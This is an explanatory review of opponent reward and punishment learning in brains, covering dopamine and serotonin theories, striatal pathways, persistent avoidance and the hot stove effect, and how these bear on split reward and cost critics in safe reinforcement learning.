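# Opponent reward and punishment learning in brains as a model for AI safety

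## Reward, punishment and the proposed comparison with AI

Animals learn what to approach and what to avoid through partly separate brain systems. The appetitive system seeks good outcomes and the aversive system avoids bad ones, so they often push behaviour in opposite directions, an arrangement called opponency. Some AI systems have a similar design, with one component that learns to predict reward and another that learns to predict penalties or harm. The comparison raises the questions of whether AI systems should also keep reward and punishment learning partly separate, and whether they would then develop the disorders that accompany this separation in brains. The main candidate is excessive avoidance, which sacrifices more than the danger justifies or continues after the danger has gone.

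Engineers already build on the comparison. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, cite the brain's distinct reward and punishment pathways as the reason their robot-navigation system learns separately from good and bad outcomes. *Brain-SAD* (2026) describes driving agents that maximise reward while keeping a modelled fear reaction within a limit. Resemblance to a brain does not by itself justify either design. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends working out which reward functions the brain implements, but cautions that an AI system need not reproduce them exactly, since the right values for it may differ from a person's.

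### Value, the prediction error and the critic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts in an environment) learns from the rewards and punishments that follow its actions. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy, and the aim is to learn a policy that brings as much reward as possible over the long run. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn.

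*Opponency Revisited* (Boureau and Dayan, 2010) uses an animal in a maze to illustrate the central problem. Some rooms hold food or water, others hold shocks or predators, and each room has exits to a few others. The animal has to look beyond the next room when it chooses an exit, because a room with food may lead to a room with a predator. It therefore needs to estimate each room's value, which is the rewards minus the punishments it can expect if it starts there and keeps to its policy. If these values are accurate, the animal can choose the best exit by picking the one that leads to the room with the highest value.

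Values have to be consistent with one another. The value of one room should equal the reward or punishment that comes next plus the value of the room after it. Where the two sides differ, the agent has made a prediction error, which is the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the room, or more generally the state, at time $t$. The term $r_{t+1}$ is the reward or punishment that follows, $V$ is the agent's current estimate of value, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant outcomes count for less. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, known as the learning rate:

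$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Suppose an agent values a room at 5, receives a reward of 8 on leaving it, and the task ends there. The prediction error is 3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 5.3. If the agent had received a punishment of minus 5 instead, the error would have been minus 10 and the estimate would have fallen to 4. For tasks with one step, the rule reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of animal conditioning.

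An agent that learns only in this way, without a map of its environment, has to experience a change before its values reflect it. If someone removes the predator from a distant room, the room keeps its low value until the agent goes back. An agent that plans with a map can revise its choices as soon as it learns of the change. Researchers call these methods model-free and model-based learning, and Boureau and Dayan review evidence that brains use both at once.

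A critic is the part of a learning system that estimates how much future reward or cost to expect. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common actor–critic design, in which the critic also computes the prediction error and a second part, the actor, uses that error to adjust the policy.

In the equations above, $r is a single number that food increases and a shock decreases. A single-signal learner adds reward and punishment together before it learns, so a large enough reward cancels a shock. A split learner keeps separate estimates of future reward and future punishment or cost. In Wang and Uchibe's design, positive feedback goes to one set of values and negative feedback to another, and each set has its own prediction error and learning rate.

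### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

The equations don't specify how an animal acts on its predictions. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome that will arrive whatever the animal does. The cue then triggers a Pavlovian response, a reflex-like reaction such as salivating, approaching, freezing or withdrawing, whether or not the reaction helps. In instrumental learning, the animal learns which actions to take from the consequences they have had. For example, a rat presses a lever more often because pressing has brought food.

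An automatic response to reward can conflict with the action that obtains it. *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) describes an experiment in which a cup of food moved away from chicks at twice their speed when they approached it, and towards them when they walked away. The chicks' automatic tendency to approach food, useful almost everywhere else, was the wrong policy there. People have milder versions of this bias. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, volunteers were much better at learning to act for a reward and to hold back to avoid punishment than at learning to hold back for a reward and to act to avoid punishment.

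That result bears on what an "aversive system" is. Whether an outcome is good or bad is separate from whether the best response is to act or hold still, but brains are biased to link the two. One common aversive response is behavioural inhibition, which means holding back or stopping action when punishment or a conflict between reward and threat is expected. A threatened animal may also fight or run.

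### Fear conditioning, punishment and active avoidance

Three kinds of aversive learning are easy to confuse because each can make an animal give up a reward. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) distinguishes them by how the harm relates to the animal's behaviour.

| | When the harm comes | What the animal learns | Effect on reward seeking | How fast the learning fades |
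|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear conditioning | After a cue, whatever the animal does | The cue predicts harm | General suppression | Slowly |
| Punishment | After a particular action | The action brings harm | Less of the punished action | Rapidly |
| Active avoidance | Unless the animal acts | The action prevents harm | Avoidance takes its place | Slowly |

Punishment teaches an animal to withhold an action, while active avoidance teaches it to perform one. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less if each press also delivers a shock, but more if pressing instead prevents shocks.

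Even the simpler of these results is hard to interpret. A rat that stops pressing may have learned that pressing causes the shock, or it may have come to fear the lever and the chamber, so that their presence suppresses whatever it was doing. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues recommend adding a second lever that delivers food and never shocks. If the rat avoids only the punished lever, it has learned about its own action; if it abandons both, fear is the better explanation. Fear usually contributes most in early sessions and weakens later, because a rat that has stopped pressing no longer receives shocks in the chamber. A drug or brain manipulation that changes how often rats press under threat of shock may have altered any of several kinds of learning. Fear and active avoidance fade slowly once the harm stops, so they are more likely to cause excessive avoidance than punishment, whose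 effect often disappears soon after the shocks stop.

One hypothesis is that shocks, bitter tastes and lost money all engage a common aversive system, which suppresses reward seeking by inhibiting the appetitive system. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues find some psychological and neural evidence for this hypothesis, but they say the supposed equivalence of different punishers is poorly understood.

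### Dopamine, serotonin and the striatum

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain send to the striatum, the prefrontal cortex and other regions. The firing of these neurons closely resembles the prediction error $\delta$ in the equation above (Avery and Krichmar, 2017, *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*), but they also respond to novel or striking events that carry no reward.

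Serotonin, another messenger, comes from the raphe nuclei in the brainstem and reaches almost the whole forebrain. Researchers have linked it to harm aversion, anxiety and the ability to wait for a delayed reward. Some theories treat it as dopamine's aversive opponent, but Boureau and Dayan found little agreement on whether such an opponent exists or what it does.

The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) recounts how brain imaging showed that the striatum, once thought of as a reward region, is also involved in learning about pain. Many of its output neurons fall into two classes, named after the dopamine receptors they mainly carry. D1 neurons form the direct pathway, which tends to promote action, and D2 neurons form the indirect pathway, which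 tends to suppress it.

*Surprises From the Basal Ganglia* reports that in mice, stimulating the direct pathway (D1 neurons) acted as a reward and stimulating the indirect pathway (D2 neurons) was aversive. It also reports later work in which learning changed and even reversed these roles, which suggests that D1 and D2 neurons are not simply the appetitive and aversive systems themselves.

Boureau and Dayan give one reason why a brain might need paired systems. A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a single scale from very bad to very good is awkward for neurons to represent. A computer can store negative numbers as easily as positive ones, so a case for separate learners in AI has to rest on a different reason.

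### The comparison in its simplest form

The comparison pairs an artificial agent's reward critic with the brain's appetitive system, and the agent's cost critic with the brain's aversive system. The cost critic estimates only future cost or harm and is kept separate from the reward critic.

Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, make the link most directly. They suggest that a Pavlovian fear system, by softly discouraging behaviour that would lead to too much pain, resembles constrained optimisation, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cost under a set limit. The match is loose even in their example model, from Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. The fear system in that model learns only about punishment, but the instrumental system learns from reward and punishment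 combined, so the model has an aversive critic but no purely appetitive one.

Mahajan and Seymour argue that a separate punishment value makes an agent safer because no reward, however large, can overwrite what the agent has learned about harm. In a single-signal learner, later gains can make up for early losses, which is reasonable when the losses are small but not when one of them is fatal. However, Mahajan and colleagues accept that a single instrumental system with a higher sensitivity to punishment might behave in much the same way, and they do not claim that a separate fear system is necessary. Experiments should therefore compare a learner that has separate reward and punishment values with a single-signal learner that weighs punishment just as heavily. If the single-signal learner gives punishment less weight, that difference may explain any safety advantage of the separate values.

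Split learners also do not all pursue safety in the same sense. Wang and Uchibe point out that constrained methods try to prevent failures, whereas their own approach learns from them. A robot can learn about walls by hitting them in a simulator, but the same method would be unacceptable for a machine whose first serious mistake could injure someone.

The worry about disorders has a similar source. Schulz and Dayan argue that any agent making decisions in a complex, changing world has to rely on approximations, which leaves it open to some of the failures psychiatrists see in people. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that anxiety and chronic pain may arise when the fear system keeps its influence after the surroundings have become predictable. A record of harm that rewards cannot erase would protect an agent from being tempted back into danger, but it could also keep the agent away from a place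 that has since become safe, particularly if the agent never returns to find out.

Each part of the comparison needs its own test. Brains may mix reward and punishment more than the pairing implies, or may be divided along other lines, such as between acting and holding back. A cost critic may resemble the brain's aversive system only superficially. Even if the pairing holds, researchers would still need to test whether the split makes artificial agents safer and whether it also causes excessive avoidance.

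### Two paths

A simple example for comparing the designs is an agent that chooses repeatedly between two paths. The safe path always gives a reward of 4, while the risky path always gives 10 but also carries a 20% chance of a shock worth −20. The shock lowers the risky path's average by 4 (0.2 × 20) to 6, which is still higher than the safe path's 4.

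## Theories of dopamine and serotonin as opponents

In 1967 the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that rewards of every kind excite one appetitive system in the brain, punishments of every kind excite one aversive system, and each system inhibits the other. A path where an animal always finds food but gets a shock one time in five would therefore engage both systems.

Some evidence for this pairing comes from an effect called blocking. If a light already predicts a shock and an experimenter then adds a tone to the light, an animal learns little about the tone because it already expects the shock. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) cites work in which a signal that food will not come also blocks learning about a shock. Food and shocks have little in common physically, so this suggests that losing food and receiving a shock excite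 the same aversive system.

*An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) described an opposition that unfolds over time, drawing on experiments in which dogs received a series of 10-second shocks. In the first session the dogs were terrified during the shocks and subdued afterwards. After many daily sessions they only whined during the shocks, and on release they rushed about in what the experimenters called "a fit of joy". Their heart rates changed in the same way. Early shocks raised some dogs' heart rates by 150 beats a minute, and the rate then fell 20 to 30 beats below normal for up to a minute. Later shocks barely raised it, but the fall afterwards could exceed 50 beats and last for two to five minutes.

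According to Solomon and Corbit, a strong feeling consists of two processes. A fast primary process lasts as long as the event that causes it. A slower opponent process, with the opposite emotional sign, builds up during the event and outlasts it. The animal feels the difference between the two. Repetition strengthens the opponent process, so a frightening event that recurs causes less terror while it lasts and more relief afterward. The same mechanism would explain why regular opiate users feel less pleasure from each dose and worse craving between doses.

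### The 2002 model: fast signals

Daw and colleagues set out to explain both kinds of opposition with the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They started from a weakness in the standard account of dopamine, in which dopamine neurons fire above their resting rate when an outcome is better than expected and below it when the outcome is worse. These neurons fire so slowly at rest that their rate has little room to fall. If a neuron fires four times a second at rest, a good surprise can raise its rate several times over. A bad surprise can only lower it to zero, so a disappointing meal and a predator might produce much the same pause.

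In 2002 there was also no evidence that the targets of dopamine neurons could detect pauses in the neurons' firing. Boureau and Dayan later reviewed evidence that they can, at least when an expected reward fails to arrive. D2 receptors respond to much lower concentrations of dopamine than D1 receptors, so a pause may mainly affect neurons with D2 receptors.

Serotonin was a natural candidate for signalling bad surprises. One of its main sources, the dorsal raphe nucleus, sends fibres to several areas that also receive dopamine, and drugs that boost serotonin tend to suppress the feeding and reward seeking that dopamine promotes. Daw and colleagues suggested that brief bursts of serotonin signal a prediction error for punishment, as bursts of dopamine do for reward. This was speculative because recordings from serotonin neurons had shown only a few hints of such bursts.

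### The 2002 model: slow signals

Neuroscientists call brief bursts and pauses phasic, and slowly changing background levels tonic. The tonic signals in the model come from a different definition of value. In a task that never ends, the sum of future rewards can grow without limit. The discount factor $\gamma$ is one way to prevent this. Another is to count each reward only by how far it exceeds the average:

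$$V(s_t) = E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(r_{t+k} - \bar r\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the long-run average reward per time step and $E$ denotes the expected value. The prediction error loses $\gamma$ and gains $\bar r$:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} - \bar r + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The agent can estimate the average as it goes along, with a small number $\omega$ that sets how quickly old rewards drop out:

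$$\bar r \leftarrow \omega\, r_{t+1} + (1-\omega)\,\bar r$$

The slow signals have the opposite sign to the fast ones because $\bar r$ has a minus sign in front of it. A reward raises the prediction error when it arrives, but a high average reward lowers it, because the agent measures each new reward against the average. Food once a minute disappoints an animal that is used to food every ten seconds. Daw and colleagues therefore assigned average reward to dopamine's opponent and proposed that tonic serotonin tracks it.

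For punishment the signs reverse. Let $r$ now stand for rewards only, $a$ for the size of a punishment and $\bar a$ for the average punishment. The full error is then:

$$\delta_t = (r_{t+1} - \bar r) - (a_{t+1} - \bar a) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A punishment lowers the prediction error, but high average punishment raises it, because a moment without punishment is a relief when punishment is common. Daw and colleagues therefore proposed that tonic dopamine tracks average punishment. This could also explain the puzzling finding that footshocks raise dopamine levels in rats.

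Without the two averages, what remains is the fast part of the error, $\delta^p_t = r_{t+1} - a_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The model gives most of the positive part to dopamine ($D$) and most of the negative part to serotonin ($S$):

$$D_t = m[\delta^p_t]^+ - (1-m)[\delta^p_t]^- + \bar a$$

$$S_t = m[\delta^p_t]^- - (1-m)[\delta^p_t]^+ + \bar r$$

The term $[\delta^p_t]^+$ is the size of the fast error when it is positive, $[\delta^p_t]^-$ is its size when it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The mixing weight $m$ is slightly below 1, so that dopamine still dips a little after a bad surprise, as recordings show. Subtracting $S$ from $D$ gives the full error.

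An animal that always takes the risky path gets an average reward of 10 and an average punishment of 4. It is in the same state before and after each trip, so the two values cancel. With $m$ at 0.8, the signals are as follows.

| | Trip without a shock | Trip with a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Fast error | 10 | −10 |
| Dopamine | 12 | 2 |
| Serotonin | 8 | 18 |
| Dopamine minus serotonin | 4 | −16 |

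The bottom row is each trip's payoff minus the path's average payoff of 6. Over many trips the two differences cancel, because the animal makes four trips without a shock for every trip with one.

The slow signals reproduce much of Solomon and Corbit's pattern. When rewards begin, $\bar r$ is still zero, so the error is large. As $\bar r$ rises, each reward produces a smaller error, which matches the fading pleasure. When the rewards stop, only the $-\bar r$ term remains, and the animal feels worse than it did before they began until the average falls back to zero. The growth of the dogs' relief from one day to the next is harder to explain. A single running average would return to zero between sessions, though separate averages stored for each place could persist.

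Daw and colleagues acknowledged other gaps. Suppose an animal has learned that a cue cancels an expected reward, and then sees the cue alone. The model predicts a loss, so its error is positive when no loss occurs, yet dopamine neurons do not fire more. The model can explain this if serotonin falls instead, but Daw and colleagues had no independent reason to divide the error that way.

These equations split the prediction error between two transmitters but use a single value, $V$, for both food and shocks. Daw and colleagues also sketched a learner that splits the value, so that $V = V^+ - V^-$ and each part learns mainly from its own error. When food stops following a cue, $V^-$ can rise to cancel $V^+$ while $V^+$ stays the same. The animal stops responding but keeps the old association, which would explain why extinguished responses often return without further training. In the same way,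 a fear could survive after the animal learns that a cue has become safe.

### A second axis, from action to inhibition

In 2010, Boureau and Dayan concluded that the 2002 model, which Dayan had co-authored, was untenable. The model focused on whether outcomes are good or bad and left out Pavlovian responses, which tie good outcomes to action and bad ones to stillness. They therefore crossed the axis from reward to punishment with a second axis, from vigorous action to inhibition.

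| | The animal needs to act | The animal needs to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **To gain a reward** | It presses a lever for food. Its automatic tendency to approach helps. | It waits for food that would retreat if approached. Its automatic tendency to approach gets in the way. |
| **To avoid a punishment** | It presses a lever to prevent a shock (active avoidance). Its automatic tendency to freeze gets in the way. | It leaves alone a lever that delivers shocks (passive avoidance). Its automatic tendency to hold still helps. |

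Dopamine is most easily linked to acting to gain reward, and serotonin to holding back to avoid punishment. Boureau and Dayan were more confident about serotonin's link with inhibition than about its link with punishment itself.

Active avoidance is hard for these theories to explain. The threat of a shock should engage the system that suppresses movement just when the animal has to move. It is also unclear what reinforces the response, since nothing happens after a successful press. Avoidance learning also appears to depend on dopamine, which it should not if dopamine served only reward. Rats given dopamine-blocking drugs learned that a cue was dangerous but failed to learn the response that would have prevented the shock.

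Boureau and Dayan solve this by letting the zero point of the reward–punishment axis move. If a cue predicts a shock worth −20 and the rat prevents it, the outcome is 0 and the prediction error is 0 − (−20) = 20. Safety is a reward compared with the expected shock, so dopamine can strengthen the press as it would strengthen a press for food. Because most of the things a rat might do leave it in danger, strengthening the one response that leads to safety is also quicker than suppressing all the others.

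The relief must not outweigh the threat, or animals would seek out danger just to escape it. Boureau and Dayan suggest that the size of the original punishment caps the relief. This limit may not always hold in people. Solomon and Corbit describe experienced parachutists who love to jump because of the exhilaration that follows, which can last for hours.

Moving the zero point should make an animal more vigorous only if it can do something about the punishment. Inescapable shocks offer no prospect of safety, so they should lead to stillness. However, dopamine in the prefrontal cortex also rises during inescapable shocks, which is hard to reconcile with this account. Boureau and Dayan suggest that the rise may occur only while the animal is finding out whether it can escape.

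The zero point can also move the other way. An animal that expects food may treat losing it as a punishment, which would help it learn to hold back. But animals have great difficulty with tasks that penalise approach, so this adjustment seems to work less well than the one for safety.

### Tonic serotonin as average punishment

The link between reward and action led researchers to reverse the roles of the slow (tonic) dopamine and serotonin signals. *Serotonin and Dopamine* (Cools, Nakamura and Daw, 2010) built on a model by Yael Niv and colleagues of how fast an animal should work. Acting quickly takes energy, but acting slowly delays every later reward. A three-second delay loses 6 units of reward when rewards average 2 units a second, but only 1.5 when they average 0.5. An animal should therefore work faster where rewards are frequent. If tonic dopamine tracks average reward, that would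 explain why dopamine affects both motivation and movement.

Punishments that result from an animal's own actions have the opposite effect, because acting faster brings more of them and the animal does better by slowing down. Cools and colleagues proposed that tonic serotonin tracks average punishment, which would explain its link to both aversion and inhibition. On the risky path, the 2002 model sets tonic serotonin at 10 and tonic dopamine at 4, and the new proposal swaps these values.

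Boureau and Dayan also abandoned the earlier assignment and explained why the original arguments for it were weak. Computing the prediction error requires subtracting the average reward, but neurons could do this by adapting to a steady input, without a second transmitter. If the rise in dopamine after footshocks partly reflects an attempt to reach safety, it doesn't require a signal for average punishment either.

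Waiting takes up an animal's time, just as working does. Higher tonic serotonin should make that time seem less valuable, so the animal should more often choose a large reward later over a small one now. The proposal thus connects serotonin with patience, which an earlier theory had treated as a separate function.

This reasoning covers only punishments that actions cause. When harm will arrive unless the animal acts, slowing down makes things worse. Cools and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism handles active avoidance, and note that lowering serotonin impairs passive avoidance but leaves active avoidance intact or improves it. The fast half of the 2002 theory also remains in doubt. Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, found no direct evidence that serotonin neurons signal punishment errors.

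### Opponents within the dopamine system

Opponent learning may not require serotonin. Collins and Frank (2014), in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, place both opponents in the striatum, where a rise in dopamine excites D1 neurons and suppresses D2 neurons, and a fall does the reverse. One prediction error can then train two opposing sets of connections.

Their opponent actor model has an ordinary critic, which learns a single value $V(a)$ for each action $a$ from the prediction error $\delta = r - V(a)$. Here $r$ is again the net outcome, with punishments counted as negative. The same error then adjusts two weights for the action, $G$ ("go") for D1 neurons and $N$ ("no go") for D2 neurons:

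$$G(a) \leftarrow G(a) + \alpha_G\,G(a)\,\delta$$

$$N(a) \leftarrow N(a) - \alpha_N\,N(a)\,\delta$$

Each weight's update is multiplied by the weight itself, so strong weights change more than weak ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 1 raises a $G$ of 1 to 1.1 and a $G$ of 2 to 2.2. Without this multiplication, $N$ would mirror $G$ and add no information. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* (Jaskir, Frank and Liljeholm, 2023) explains that the multiplication makes $G$ better at telling apart actions that often bring reward, and $N$ better at telling apart actions that seldom do.

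When the animal chooses, the dopamine level at that moment, $\rho$, sets how much each weight counts:

$$Act(a) = \beta(1+\rho)\,G(a) - \beta(1-\rho)\,N(a)$$

The number $\beta$ controls how reliably the animal picks the action with the higher score. Suppose training has left the risky path with a $G$ of 3 and an $N$ of 2, and the safe path with a $G$ of 1.5 and an $N$ of 0.8. With $\beta$ at 1 and dopamine balanced ($\rho = 0$), the scores are 1 and 0.7, and the model's choice rule selects the risky path 57% of the time. Without any new learning, raising $\rho$ to 0.5 increases this to 84%, and lowering it to −0.5 cuts it to 26%. *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025) still treats dopamine in the striatum as a control on the balance between costs and benefits.

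The model has two actors but is not a split learner, because its critic combines reward and punishment before either actor learns. $N$ tracks how far outcomes fall short of expectations, whether or not they cause harm. A missed meal strengthens $N$ as much as a shock does if both produce the same error, but an artificial cost critic would not respond to the missed meal.

The update rules also have a flaw. Equal good and bad surprises shrink both weights, which eventually approach zero over long training. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 1 followed by an error of −1 takes $G$ from 1 to 1.1 to 0.99, and $N$ from 1 to 0.9 to 0.99. Jaskir and colleagues correct this in a revised model, OpAL*, by rescaling the errors and reducing the learning rates as the agent becomes more certain. OpAL* also raises dopamine when it estimates that more than half of its choices bring reward,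 and lowers it when fewer do.

In simulations, OpAL* found the best option more reliably than several standard algorithms, especially when rewards were scarce and there were many options. This argument for opponent learners does not depend on the limits of neurons, so it could apply to AI. However, it concerns finding rewards efficiently, not avoiding harm. Where rewards are plentiful, OpAL* gives less weight to past outcomes that were worse than expected, which could be dangerous if the same environment also held a rare but serious hazard.

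### What experiments should find

The theories make different predictions about the same experiments. The last column of the table includes Jaskir and colleagues' changes to the opponent actor model.

| Experiment | Daw and colleagues | Boureau and Dayan; Cools and colleagues | Opponent actor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long run of frequent rewards | Tonic serotonin rises | Tonic dopamine rises and the animal works faster | Dopamine rises and choices become riskier |
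| A long run of inescapable shocks | Tonic dopamine rises | Tonic serotonin rises and the animal slows down | Dopamine falls, if shocks count as failures to gain reward |
| An unexpected shock | A burst of serotonin and a small dip in dopamine | Probably a burst of serotonin | A dip in dopamine, which strengthens D2 connections for the last action |
| Learning to prevent a shock | A burst of dopamine at a signal of safety | Dopamine rises because the animal can reach safety by acting | Dopamine strengthens D1 connections for the successful action |

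Studying how animals learn to prevent a shock does little to distinguish the theories, because all of them give dopamine a role. Boureau and Dayan recommend experiments that vary the outcome and the required response independently, so that animals or people must sometimes act and sometimes hold still, both to gain reward and to avoid punishment. If the 2002 model is right, the two transmitters should track the outcome regardless of the response. If the second axis matters, dopamine should also track the need to act, and serotonin the need to hold back.

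In the opponent actor model, the effect of an intervention depends mainly on its timing. Stimulating D2 neurons just after an action should teach an animal to avoid that action in future, while stimulating them during a choice should immediately make an option less attractive. Collins and Frank cite experiments in mice that found both effects. These results support opponency between D1 and D2 neurons but do not rule out a further role for serotonin, which can alter dopamine release.

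Serotonin's role is harder to test. In the 2002 model, only the difference between the dopamine and serotonin signals has to match the prediction error. A signal missing from dopamine could therefore appear in serotonin, so researchers need to record both. Drugs and diets that change serotonin mainly alter its tonic level, but they can have the opposite effect on its brief bursts. If behaviour then changes, researchers cannot tell which signal caused it.

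## Theories of why avoidance persists after the danger has gone

When a rat presses a lever in time to prevent a shock, nothing happens, just as nothing happens while it grooms or sleeps. Relief from the expected shock can explain why the rat learns to press, as Boureau and Dayan suggested. But an animal that keeps avoiding shocks should come to expect none, feel no relief and stop. Yet many animals continue long after the experimenter has switched off the shocks.

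### Fear and relief

The American psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed the influential two-factor theory in 1947. It combines Pavlovian and instrumental learning (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015, *Avoidance learning*). A tone that precedes shocks comes to trigger fear. The animal then finds an action that ends the tone, and the drop in fear strengthens that action. In Mowrer's view, the animal is escaping from the tone, and preventing the shock is only a by-product.

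Animals can learn that other cues predict no shock. *Safety out of control* (2016) reviews evidence that these safety signals reduce fear and that animals will work to produce them, as they would for a reward. This fits Konorski's proposal, since a cue that suppresses the aversive system would reduce that system's inhibition of the appetitive one.

Rats also learn to prevent shocks that arrive at regular intervals without any tone, which is hard to explain with Mowrer's theory that avoidance is escape from a warning. His defenders suggested that the passage of time serves as the warning.

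### Avoidance without fear

Experiments on dogs in the early 1950s raised a more serious difficulty. Richard Solomon, who later developed the opponent-process theory with Corbit, worked with colleagues to train dogs to avoid shocks by jumping a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The experimenters then sounded the buzzer repeatedly without shocks, which normally extinguishes fear. If fear drove the jumping, the dogs should have stopped, but they kept jumping, in one experiment for all 200 test trials. By then they were jumping before their bodies showed signs of fear, so a drop in fear could not have been rewarding each jump.

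Solomon and Lyman Wynne suggested in 1954 that a quick jump ends the buzzer before fear can build up, which protects the fear from extinction. If a dog is slow one day, the fear returns and relief strengthens the jump again. This theory doesn't easily explain why dogs kept jumping after the experimenters had tried to extinguish the fear directly.

An actor–critic model explains persistent avoidance better. *Safety out of control* links the critic to fear learning in Mowrer's theory and the actor to response learning. Suppose the critic values the buzzer at −20 and the safe side of the barrier at 0. The first successful jump then produces a prediction error of 20. If both parts have a learning rate of 0.1, the buzzer's value and the actor's tendency to jump both rise by 2.

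| Successful jumps so far | Critic's value for the buzzer | Actor's tendency to jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 1 | −18 | 2 |
| 10 | −7.0 | 13.0 |
| 20 | −2.4 | 17.6 |
| 40 | −0.3 | 19.7 |

The fear fades because the buzzer now leads to safety. The tendency to jump stops growing, but nothing weakens it, because no jump has turned out worse than predicted. Even if jumping takes effort, the critic's prediction comes to include that effort, and the prediction error returns to zero. Sounding the buzzer without shocks changes the critic's estimate but leaves the actor's habit in place. The dog would have to try standing still to learn that it has a better outcome.

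This explanation still leaves out innate defences, as *Safety out of control* points out. Animals quickly learn to avoid a shock when the required response is one they would make in danger anyway, such as running. When the innate response is harmful, they may be unable to stop it. In one experiment, squirrel monkeys pulled at their leashes when shocked, although each pull brought the next shock sooner. Krypotos and colleagues also found an avoidance tendency in people that relief could not have strengthened. After seeing a shape paired with shocks, volunteers were quicker to make a symbolic movement away from it than towards it, even though the experimenters had removed the electrodes.

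Punishing an avoidance response can make it stronger. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, describes rats that had learned to run to avoid either a shock or a loud horn. When the experimenter later punished them for running, they stopped sooner if the punishment was different from the one they had learned to avoid. A familiar punishment may renew the fear that originally made the rats run. Adding a penalty is therefore an unreliable way to reduce excessive avoidance.

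### Protection from extinction

Avoidance can also preserve the belief that danger remains. An animal that stays away from a place gets no evidence about whether it has become safe. Even an animal that still encounters the warning signal may think its own response prevented the shock. Psychologists call this protection from extinction.

Prediction errors explain the second case. Suppose a tone has a value of −20 and a rat has learned that pressing a lever cancels the shock, which gives the press a value of 20. Together they predict 0, and the outcome is 0 because no shock comes, so there is no error and neither value changes. If the experimenter blocks the lever, the tone alone predicts −20. When no shock comes, the error is 20, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the tone's value rises to −18. In the dog example, the fear faded because the critic learned a value only for the buzzer and none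 for the jump.

Evidence from rats is mixed. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), rats learned to step onto a platform when a tone warned of a shock. The experimenters then blocked the platform and played the tone without shocks for four days. Rats with 20 days of avoidance training at first froze as much as rats with 8 days, but their fear faded far less. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) compared rats that could avoid shocks with partners that could not, and found no difference in how well they later learned that the tone was safe. The 2024 study isolates the effect of avoidance better, because the rats that trained longer in the 2020 study also had more experience of the tone. However, the rats in the 2024 study had only about two days of avoidance training, so a long-standing habit might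 still matter.

Protection from extinction also helps to explain why the effect of punishment sometimes fades quickly and sometimes lasts. Solomon reports that animals merely detect shocks of about 0.1 milliamperes, but that as the shocks increase to about 4 milliamperes, they suppress a rewarded action temporarily, then partially, and finally completely, with no observable recovery. A rat will notice that the shocks have stopped only if it still performs the action occasionally. In Solomon's preliminary observations, puppies that had been swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets starved themselves to death when horsemeat was the only food available.

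### The hot stove effect

A learner can fall into this trap without any fear. For example, a learner might correctly estimate that the safe path always gives a reward of 4, and estimate the risky path's reward by averaging its past trips there. It always takes the path with the higher estimate. A trip on the risky path gives 10 without a shock and −10 with one. If the only shock so far came on the latest risky trip, the averages for the risky path are as follows.

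| Trip on which the shock comes | Average payoff so far | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|
| First | −10 | Abandons the risky path |
| Second | 0 | Abandons the risky path |
| Third | 3.3 | Abandons the risky path |
| Fourth | 5 | Stays on the risky path |

A shock on any of the first three trips therefore drives the learner away for good. The probability of at least one such shock is:

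$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

About 49% of these learners abandon the risky path within three tries, even though it is the better one. Later clusters of shocks drive others away, bringing the total to about 60% within 20 tries. Each learner that leaves loses an average of 2 per trip, because the risky path is worth 6 on average and the other path is worth 4. If someone then removes the shocks, the loss grows to 6 per trip, but the learner never finds out because it no longer takes the risky path.

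The organisational researchers Jerker Denrell and James March called this bias the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The bias arises because a learner that overrates a risky path keeps taking it and corrects the mistake, while one that underrates the path stays away and leaves the mistake uncorrected.

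The learner in this example is a single-signal learner, so its avoidance does not persist because it keeps reward and punishment apart. A split learner that averaged rewards and punishments separately would estimate a reward of 10 and a punishment of 20 times the share of trips with a shock. Subtracting the punishment from the reward gives the same number that the single-signal learner uses, so the two would make the same choice on every trip.

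The obvious remedy is to explore by sometimes trying the risky path again. If the danger has gone, three trips without a shock are enough to raise the path's average to 5 after a shock on the first trip. A learner that tried the risky path on one trip in ten would therefore need about 30 trips to recover. But if the danger were still there, the same exploration would bring more shocks, and a fatal hazard would leave no chance to learn.

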